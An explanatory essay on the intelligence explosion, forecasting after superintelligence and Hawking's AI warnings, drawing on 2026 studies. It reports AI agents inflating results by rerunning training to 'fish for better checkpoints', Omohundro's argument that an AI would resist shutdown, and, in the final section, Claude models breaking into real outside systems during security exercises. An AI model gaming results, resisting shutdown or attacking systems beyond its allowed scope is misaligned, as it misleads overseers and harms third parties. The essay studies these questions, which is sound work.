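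Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgements based on uncertain inputs. Software also has limits, because signals take time to cross a chip and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs.

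A shortage of computing power could also slow an intelligence explosion, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million brilliant AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips will spend much of their time waiting. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

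### Tests of AI systems as researchers

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents had six days, $3,000 in credits to run the models, further credits for computer chips and full internet access, but the papers' findings were not online. The papers' authors then graded the agents' results as they would grade a conference submission.

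The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers clearly failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and then presented the weak negative results as findings. In both cases they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction, and they finished with more than half their model credits unspent. The main runs used Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

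Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the test avoids a problem with ordinary peer review, where a developer can submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models a narrower task. Each had to invent a training method that would match one from a recent human paper, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

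Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This matters for an intelligence explosion because research slows down if people have to check every result. Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training but still did not match its result, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, although they say progress has been exceptionally fast. Their result so far covers only one human invention.

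Later tests show the same divide. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In its earlier data, the length of tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long people need, doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of six models, including the two strongest public ones, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

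### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems can speed up research long before they can do it alone. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current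 acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The tasks also had clear answers, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed at work that required judgement. Both findings can be true, because a laboratory can move faster if people choose the questions and AI systems do the engineering, even though those systems would produce poor research on their own.

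In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labour must increase for better algorithms alone to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Because progress also comes from more computing power, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments does not grow faster, research labour has to increase by the square of that number, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas have also become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

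If that estimate is right, each researcher does ten days' work in a day. But ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. A twelvefold speed-up also means that the tasks still done at their old pace took up no more than a twelfth of the original working time. That is hard to reconcile with agents that lack research judgement, unless judgement took up very little of a researcher's time or the staff overestimate their gains.

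The doubling could also be a one-time increase from AI tools, after which the rate of progress stays at its new level. Growth would then be exponential both before and after the increase. An intelligence explosion requires the rate to keep rising as the tools improve. METR found no strong diminishing returns, which is evidence for further acceleration, but one year of faster progress at one company is too little data to estimate p.

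### Forecasts of timing

Like Good, Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI too soon. In 1996 he predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers was more careful, saying in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not before 2100. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, almost 3,000 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

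Some recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data. If that trend continued, Anthropic's Claude models would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She presents this as what the trend implies if nothing interferes.

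In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about how soon superintelligence might arrive. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. The comparison between mathematics and AI research is weaker than it looks, because a computer can check a proof, while it may take months of experiments to learn whether an AI research direction was worth pursuing.

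Two weeks later, in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil told Patel's audience that there was about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. That is about a decade from Patel's estimate, but still within the thirty years in which Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI.

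## Whether the future beyond superintelligence can be predicted

Patel and Erdil were forecasting when superhuman AI will arrive, but Vinge doubted that anyone could forecast what would happen afterwards. He described in his 1993 essay how science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set unimaginable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable much sooner.

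With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. To predict what a mind will do, one has to think at least as well as it does.
2. No human thinks as well as a superintelligence.
3. Once superintelligences exist, their decisions will shape events.
4. So people cannot predict events after superintelligences exist.

Step 2 is true by definition, at least for nearly all intellectual work. Steps 1 and 3 can be disputed, and so can the inference from them to the conclusion.

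### Whether it takes an equal mind to predict a mind

Step 1 is the strong claim of what Yudkowsky called the event-horizon school. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play those moves and be as good at chess as Deep Blue, so step 1 is right about predicting every move.

Most predictions require much less. If an opponent captures Deep Blue's queen and Deep Blue can safely recapture, a beginner will guess that move. A spectator can also forecast the result without foreseeing any moves. The result gets easier to forecast as the gap in skill widens, even though the moves get harder to foresee. Yudkowsky himself made this argument in reply to Vinge in later essays.

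The reply works for chess because the spectator knows Deep Blue's goal is to win, and the rules define winning. Nothing comparable defines what a superintelligence would want. A forecaster who doesn't know its goals can predict only that it will probably achieve them.

### Forecasts from goals, competition and physics

In "Singularity and Predictability", his contribution to a 1998 symposium, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Bostrom argued that people could know a superintelligence's goals. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what those minds value. He thought that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, and that its technology would let it remake the world to suit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence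 appears, and work out what world each would lead to. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because the initial values would set events on a track that they would follow to the end.

He did not think the forecast would be easy even then. If the chosen value were pleasure, someone would still have to calculate which arrangement of matter produces the most of it. The forecast also fails if the creators make a serious mistake and the machine ends up with values nobody intended.

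Hutter gives another reason to doubt that the creators' values would last. He expects people to lose control as AI systems build further AI systems that compete for computing power. Systems that want more computing power will tend to get it and spread, until most systems want it, whatever the first ones wanted. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent competitors, and a single dominant mind would not face this pressure from competition. Which of their forecasts is better therefore depends partly on how many superintelligences there are. Two conflicting forecasts are far from reliable foresight, but narrowing the future to a few possibilities is more than Vinge's wall would allow.

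The physicist Michael Nielsen made a similar point in the same symposium. He argued that predicting an event means giving some outcomes a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence suggested that he very likely would. On this view, ruling out some futures counts as prediction, and physics rules out many. For example, Einstein's special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so even a superintelligence probably can't signal faster than light.

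People can also discover a limit before they know which technologies it will constrain. In 1982, two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer science has similar limits. The problem called Succinct Circuit Value is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no program on an ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently.

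Nielsen conceded that such limits are "arguably not so interesting". Knowing that nothing travels faster than light does not help anyone predict whether there will still be elections. Forecasters can predict more by combining physics with a guess about a superintelligence's goals. Bostrom, for example, predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

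Kurzweil forecasts further than most past the point where Vinge thought prediction would fail. He gives a date for the merger of humans and machines and describes the minds that would result. This does not show that Vinge was wrong, because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2045.

### Whether superintelligence would shape everything

Nielsen also questioned step 3. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, or be able to, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could both reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly occupy different niches. If superintelligent machines also occupied their own niche, the rest of human life might stay about as predictable as it is now.

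Another contributor to the symposium expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would have to wait for experimental results, raise money and work with slower people and companies. Even if it appeared suddenly, its effects would spread gradually.

These objections support short-term forecasts. Slow institutions make next year easier to predict than the next century, because a company cannot rebuild its factories overnight. But if a superintelligence could take over and instead leaves people alone, it has chosen to do so. Predicting that it will keep leaving them alone means predicting its goals, so the forecast depends on the answer to Bostrom's question.

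### Detail, kind and comprehension

Eden uses the event horizon to say that people could not "understand or foresee" what follows a singularity. But it is possible to understand something without foreseeing it, or to foresee it without understanding it, and the claim involves at least three different limits.

Some events can be predicted in outline but not in detail. A lottery organiser cannot name tonight's winning numbers but knows that six balls will be drawn and how many tickets are likely to win. A superintelligence's plans would almost certainly be unpredictable in detail, as Deep Blue's moves were.

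Other events are unpredictable in kind, because forecasters lack the concepts to describe them. A magistrate in 1800 who tried to list the crimes of the year 2000 might have foreseen more forgery but not the theft of passwords over the internet, even though a patient teacher could have explained that crime in an afternoon.

An event can also remain incomprehensible after it happens. A banker's dog will never understand a mortgage, even after watching the banker sign one, but it may know exactly when dinner comes. So a mind can predict some of what a far more intelligent mind does without understanding it. Bostrom similarly concluded that people might never grasp what posthuman life feels like and still predict a good deal of posthuman behaviour.

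Vinge's argument, if sound, would show only that people could not foresee events. His claim that people could never understand them rests on a comparison with animals, in which humans would understand posthumans as poorly as goldfish understand humans.

Hanson objected that minds do not form a single ranking in which each level is incomprehensible to the one below. Goldfish fail to understand people, he argued, because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans have language and abstract concepts that can describe minds very unlike their own. Groups of people also already manage systems that no member fully understands. Hanson saw the future as an ordinary "fog of possibilities" that thickens with distance, rather than the wall Vinge described. He begged Vinge to stop calling the future unknowable, because the word discouraged clever people from thinking about it. Vinge himself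 made guesses about the world after the singularity in his 1993 essay, including that it would still have plenty of work for machines of merely human intelligence.

Hanson's objection is persuasive about whether people could understand the concepts, but less so about whether they could get through the amount of explanation required. People who could in principle follow any explanation might still not live long enough to finish it.

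### Hutter's outsiders and insiders

Time is central to Hutter's account of what people would see. He imagines a society of software minds, perhaps uploads at first, living in a simulated world. He calls these minds "insiders" and the ordinary humans who watch them "outsiders."

In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, the society converts a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. The outsiders see factories build machines to the insiders' designs, but soon events move too fast for them to follow. They can record events and replay them slowly, but if the insiders live a thousand times faster than people, one day's recording takes almost three years to watch at human pace. Eventually the recording equipment is too slow as well, and the outsiders can measure only coarse physical properties of the society, such as heat.

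The insiders might slow down to talk, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information. Hutter also argues from information theory that compressing a message removes whatever could be predicted from the rest of it, so a perfectly compressed message has no pattern and looks like random noise. Since a very efficient society would have good reasons to compress its information, Hutter doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

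That goes further than the argument supports. Encrypted bank messages also look like noise to anyone without the key, but an outsider can tell that a payment has arrived because the shop hands over the goods. If the insiders acted on the world outside, outsiders could observe the effects without reading the messages.

Outsiders would certainly notice an outward explosion, in which the computers stop improving but take over more and more matter. They would then compete for resources with minds superior to their own. Hutter thinks they could probably only flee, and would eventually fail to escape.

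The insiders might not notice a speedup. Suppose an insider takes ten minutes to drink a simulated cup of coffee, and then the whole simulation, including the minds in it, speeds up a thousandfold. The next cup takes 0.6 seconds by a clock outside, but it still takes ten minutes by the clock on the simulated wall, which has sped up as much as the drinker's thoughts. The insider could detect the change only by looking out at the real world, where everything would seem to have slowed down.

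If the speed-up is hyperbolic, an endless future inside the simulation fits into a finite time outside. For example, if the simulation runs at 1/(1 − t) times normal speed after t years outside, the number of years that have passed inside is the natural logarithm of 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1.

| Years outside | Speed of the simulation | Years lived inside |
|---|---|---|
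| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

As the outside year ends, the insiders still have an endless future ahead of them, and the outside world appears to them to slow to a halt. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a true infinity.

Hutter calls this the inverse of falling into a black hole. Distant observers see a falling astronaut slow down, but they would see the insiders speed up. The astronaut has a finite time left by their own watch, while the insiders have unlimited time by their own clocks. Both the astronaut and the insiders can pass the critical moment without feeling anything change. The comparison fails for communication, because no signal gets out of a black hole, whereas the insiders could send messages for as long as anyone could read them.

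The insiders would miss the speed-up only if it were uniform. If their minds sped up and their surroundings did not, they would notice that they had more time to think between events. Extra computing power could also go into creating more minds that run at the old speed. Society as a whole might then become more intelligent without any member feeling it.

Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might go unobserved from both inside and outside. His case is good for explosions of speed, but insiders whose own intelligence rose could detect the change by retaking an old exam, because a problem that once took them a month of simulated time would now take a minute.

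Whether outsiders could understand the insiders depends on whether intelligence has an upper limit. It has one in noughts and crosses, where a child can learn to play perfectly and no superintelligence could do better. If humans were already close to the limit for the real world, outsiders could understand the insiders from slowed-down recordings, because the insiders would be faster but hardly more intelligent. Hutter considers this unlikely but can't rule it out.

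### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians now face a milder version of the outsiders' problem. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accepted that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, which they said harms mathematics.

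Their reason was that mathematicians have valued solving problems mainly as a means to understanding. The Chinese business outlet Yicai set out the argument in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). A person who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea. Colleagues then discussed and simplified the idea, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists complained that companies have rushed to announce some AI solutions without leaving time to write them up properly or identify what is new in them. They also warned that even good ideas from AI will not add to understanding unless mathematicians develop them.

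STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of the same problem. It received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years and lists 1,665 for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. They fear that speakers will be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

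Each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. According to the *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes, and AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. These rules are a precaution and do not show how many authors fail to understand their papers. Neither does the rise in submissions, since authors who understand their work can also write faster with AI.

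Correct mathematical results can now appear before anybody understands them well, which is part of what Vinge expected, but people can still understand them afterwards. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, because each step has to follow from earlier ones by rules that people already know. Mathematicians can also study the proof for as long as they like.

Some human proofs are already too long for any one mathematician to fully absorb. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, which takes up thousands of pages written over decades. Nguyen expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular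 videos about mathematics, proposes rewarding that work by giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned.

Communities of interpreters can cope with difficult proofs, but there may be too many for them to keep up with. Suppose mathematicians can understand 100 major results a year and AI produces 200. After ten years, 1,000 results are waiting, enough for another ten years of study, and the backlog is still growing. People could understand any one result but never all of them. Hutter's outsiders fall behind in the same way when they replay their recordings.

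Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for human understanding, because a proof contains everything needed to check it. Decisions about a war or an economy cannot be checked this way. If a superintelligence advised a government to halve its interest rate, officials would have to trust the advice or wait for the results, and the results might not show whether another rate would have worked better.

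## Hawking's argument that success in creating AI could be the last event in human history

A government that cannot check a superintelligence's advice can still ignore it, but Hawking feared that people might lose that option too. The best-known version of his warning began as a comment on a film.

### The 2014 article

In spring 2014, cinemas were showing *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind is uploaded to a computer. On 1 May, The Independent published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). Hawking wrote it with Tegmark, the Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook.

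Hawking and his co-authors wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. Everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it. The writers hoped for an end to war, disease and poverty. They thought that creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history", but that it might also be the last if people failed to learn how to manage the dangers.

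In the near term, the authors worried about weapons that choose their own targets, and after that about economic upheaval. In the longer term, they saw no fundamental limit to machine intelligence, because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. Machines with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had described. They might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. The authors called such an explosive transition possible but did not say how likely it was.

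Hawking and his co-authors wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". These problems need different remedies. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but an election does not help if nobody can control the AI. Solving the second problem could make the first one worse, since AI that reliably follows orders would be more useful to a dictator.

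The authors then imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. People would probably not just reply that they would leave the lights on, but the authors thought the world was treating AI more or less this way. They saw little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes, including Tegmark's own. They were right that a distant date is no reason to wait if preparation is slow. But the aliens would come whatever people did, with their goals already settled. People decide whether to build AI, and research could influence its goals, so the case for research is stronger for AI than for the aliens.

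It is hard to know how much of the article was Hawking's own. The newspaper put his name in the headline, but *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, treats it as Russell's article with three co-authors. Hawking later repeated its central sentence under his own name.

### From the BBC interview to the last book

In December 2014 a BBC interviewer asked Hawking about his new writing software, which used a basic form of AI. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would take off on its own, redesign itself ever faster and supersede humans, because biological evolution is slow. He gave no reason for moving from "could" to "would". The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected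 people to stay in charge "for a decently long time" and thought nobody could know whether a superior machine would help, ignore or destroy them.

Hawking was more careful in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his answers. When a teacher complained that students kept picturing the Terminator, Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the warnings about AI, and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably doesn't hate ants but will still flood an anthill that is in the way.

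Hawking refused to give a date for human-level AI. He told readers not to trust anyone who was sure that it would arrive in their lifetime, or sure that it wouldn't. He argued that research should start anyway, because making AI beneficial might take decades. MIRI similarly argues that learning AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AI was 250 years away.

In October 2016 Hawking opened a £10 million research centre on the future of intelligence. His speech, which appears in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, softened his line from 2014. He now said AI "could" be the biggest event in the history of "our civilisation", rather than in all human history. He also warned of "new ways for the few to oppress the many", and said AI might develop a will of its own that conflicted with ours. That last remark doesn't fit well with the anthill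 analogy, in which the engineer who floods the anthill is only doing a job.

Hawking said in the speech that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and added, "We do not yet know which." He gave no argument that the outcome would be so extreme. That evening he also compared AI with the industrial revolution, which brought great wealth but, as he pointed out, damaged the natural world, so AI might have mixed results too.

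Hawking died in March 2018, and his book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out that October. According to SuperSummary, the book's chapter on AI repeats a line from his Reddit answers about machines whose intelligence might exceed ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

### Genetically enhanced superhumans

The press paid more attention to another passage in the book. In it, Hawking predicted that people would use genetic engineering to surpass their fellow humans and take over, as de Haldevang (2018) reported in *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*. He expected people to be able to edit intelligence and aggression within this century. Stanley-Becker (2018) adds in *Stephen Hawking feared race of superhumans able to manipulate their own DNA* that Hawking worried about the wealthy keeping the technology to themselves.

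Hawking had made the prediction more than twenty years earlier. His lecture *Life in the Universe* (Hawking, 1996) called the coming stage "self designed evolution". He expected doctors to start by repairing single-gene disorders such as cystic fibrosis. Intelligence probably involves many genes, but he was sure that people would learn to modify it during the next century. He expected governments to forbid this and some people to do it anyway, to gain a better memory or a longer life. Unimproved humans would be unable to compete and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant", while the modified humans would continue to improve themselves "at an ever-increasing rate".

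Hawking used almost the same words about AI in the BBC interview eighteen years later. In both the lecture and the interview, something redesigns itself faster and faster, and ordinary humans fall behind because they can't do the same. The 1996 lecture also mentions machines that could eventually replace life based on DNA, but Hawking brought them up calmly, in a passage about travel between stars. At the time, he thought nuclear war was the most immediate danger. By 2014 he was urging people to study how to avoid the risks of AI.

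Hawking's forecast about superhumans is weakest where it moves from losing a competition to dying out. People who lose to better-qualified rivals usually earn less, but they still live and have children. Unenhanced people would more plausibly become unimportant, especially if the enhanced also held most of the wealth and political power. Live Science's *Stephen Hawking Said 'Superhumans' Will Replace Us. Was He Right?* placed the prediction in a long tradition of famous physicists speaking outside their expertise. That is a reasonable caution about Hawking's views on genetics, but it applies less to the 2014 article, which he wrote with Russell, an AI specialist.

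### The steps of the argument

Hawking never set out his whole argument about AI in one place, but his statements fit together.

| Step | Where he made it | Support he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can in principle do what brains do | Cambridge, 2016 | None; he said that he believed it |
| No physical law stops them at our level | Article, 2014 | None beyond the statement itself |
| AI that designs AI could leave us far behind | Article, 2014, and Reddit, 2015 | Good's reasoning, and examples of descendants who surpassed their ancestors |
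| Such a system would pursue its goals competently, without malice | Reddit, 2015 | An argument about what almost any goal requires |
| Goals that differ from ours would endanger us | Reddit, 2015 | The anthill, and competition for resources |
| Biological evolution is too slow for us to keep up | BBC, 2014 | None in the interview, but figures in the 1996 lecture |

Hawking's argument concludes that success in creating AI "could" be the last event in human history, so each step needs only a serious chance of being true. To rebut it, critics have to show that a step is false or very unlikely. Hawking's claim to the BBC that humans "would" be superseded needs much stronger support.

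### Brains, computers and the laws of physics

Roger Penrose, with whom Hawking had proved theorems about singularities, rejects the first step. His argument starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that cannot be proved from those rules. Penrose argued that a mathematician can still see that the statement is true. If so, mathematicians do not think by following such rules, and no computer program can reproduce their thinking. He suspected that the brain relies on undiscovered physics connected with quantum gravity.

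The mathematician must know that the rules are consistent to see that the statement is true, and nobody knows that their own reasoning is consistent. The physicist Brian Josephson made a related objection in Times Higher Education's *On being 'dead-alive'* (1997), and reported that specialists widely considered the argument misconceived. According to Josephson, the argument rules out only a program that answers every mathematical question correctly. People make mistakes, so a program that thinks as they do could make them too. Hawking also replied to Penrose, in "Objections of an unashamed reductionist".

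Language models can now solve major open problems in mathematics, as the Fields medallists accepted in 2026. Evidently, machines have either acquired whatever special insight mathematicians have or can get such results without it. Penrose could still be right about experience. He said in an interview for the University of Oxford that what is involved in consciousness "is not to do with computation". But Hawking's claim was about what a computer can achieve, whether or not it feels anything.

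In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi agreed that full AI could end the human race, but added that the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He meant that there is no point in warning about something that will not happen. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he granted that true AI was logically possible but called it "utterly implausible", because people understand too little about brains and intelligence to know how to begin building it.

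This is a fair criticism of the 2014 article. Physics permits many things that nobody will ever build, and the article's only other evidence was investment and a few products such as Siri. The Next Web (2016) replied to Floridi that something that has not happened yet still can, but that is equally true of events nobody has reason to expect.

A better reply is that developers, who still understand brains poorly, have since trained systems that write most of the leading laboratories' code. They evidently did not need a theory of human intelligence to get that far. Floridi could answer that these systems are still not true AI, by which he meant something like the talking computers in films, but a machine can be dangerous without resembling one of those.

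Floridi (2015) also mocked forecasts that extend a curve, citing turkeys that grow until they dwarf the planet. Hawking did not make that kind of forecast. Floridi's more serious complaint was that talk of the singularity is an irresponsible distraction. But the 2014 article also discussed nearer-term problems, and on Reddit Hawking warned that most people could end up miserably poor if the owners of machines prevented any sharing of the wealth.

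### Whether a creation can surpass its creator

One Reddit user doubted that any creature could become more intelligent than its creator. Hawking replied that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. These examples do not quite address the doubt, because parents do not design their children's brains.

Chess programs are a better example, because they show that people can design something that outperforms them at a particular task. *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* by the mathematician Olle Häggström describes how a program plays many fast games against versions of itself, keeps the settings that win, and develops ways of playing that its programmers did not foresee. The best programs now play far better than the strongest grandmasters.

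That does not show that machines could surpass us as far as we surpass snails. Hawking gave no reason to think that improvements would keep coming even as they got harder to find, and this growing difficulty is Thorstad's main objection to an intelligence explosion. But Hawking said only that we "may" face such an explosion, and slower progress might just delay the danger.

### Goals without malice

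John Searle, a philosopher, argued in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that computers cannot decide to destroy us because they have no beliefs or desires. His reasoning goes back to the Chinese room thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them, and Searle held that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he explained that running a program is not enough to make a computer conscious, but he did not claim that a computer can't be conscious.

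Even if Searle is right about minds, his conclusion about danger does not follow. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) replied that the danger lies in what a machine does, and that a self-driving car can injure people without being conscious.

Searle accepts that a program might reproduce all of a person's outward behaviour. Such a program would contain something that functions as a desire, which Häggström calls a "z-desire". In his chess example, a program that has found that doubling its rooks on a certain file tends to win games will move them there, and its opponent loses whether or not the program really wanted to win. A superintelligence with a z-desire to get rid of people would be just as dangerous as one with a real desire to do so.

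The psychologist Steven Pinker has a different objection, that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate traits. Evolution combined them in humans, he argues, but engineers need not do so in machines. A biologist made much the same point to Hawking on Reddit, arguing that living things compete because natural selection favoured those that reproduced most, and that a machine has no such history.

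Hawking agreed that a designed machine could in principle have any goals. But he borrowed an argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources, because doing so makes almost any goal easier to reach. For example, a machine whose only goal was to run a railway on time would have a reason to resist being switched off and to take electricity from other users, even if it did not value power for its own sake.

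This answers Pinker's point about motives but does not show that every intelligent machine would seek power. Eden notes that Omohundro's argument covers only certain machines, such as those that improve themselves and try to maximise some measure of success, and assumes certain conditions, such as market competition. A system that performed one limited task and then stopped would have little use for more resources. Whether Hawking's "probably" is justified therefore depends on what kind of systems people build.

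Russell explained, in a reply that MIRI quotes, how a machine could cause harm while doing what it was told. If a system controls many variables but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extremes for even a slight gain. A system told to shorten a city's car journeys might remove every pedestrian crossing, because nobody had put pedestrians in the objective. In Hawking's anthill example, the ants are likewise a variable that the engineer left out.

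Eden gives the example of the sea mink, which people hunted to extinction without setting out to exterminate it. He adds that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent superintelligent beings might be to us. That does not follow, because people also build tunnels so that toads can cross roads safely. How well a weaker species fares depends on the stronger one's values as well as its intelligence. People will have some influence over the machine's values, at least at first, whereas the ants had none over the engineer's.

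A difference in goals is not enough to create the danger Hawking described, since chess players want opposite results and don't harm each other. The machine would also need the power to achieve its goals despite human opposition, and a use for something people need.

### Security tests that reached real systems

A series of incidents in 2026 allows a small test of Hawking's phrase, often shortened to "competence, not malice". In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a piece of hidden information on a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

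The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal what they had done. One model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. This may have been luck, because the same model usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from points in the record. Still, nothing suggests that the models were trying to hurt anyone. They attacked people's systems because they were trying to finish a task.

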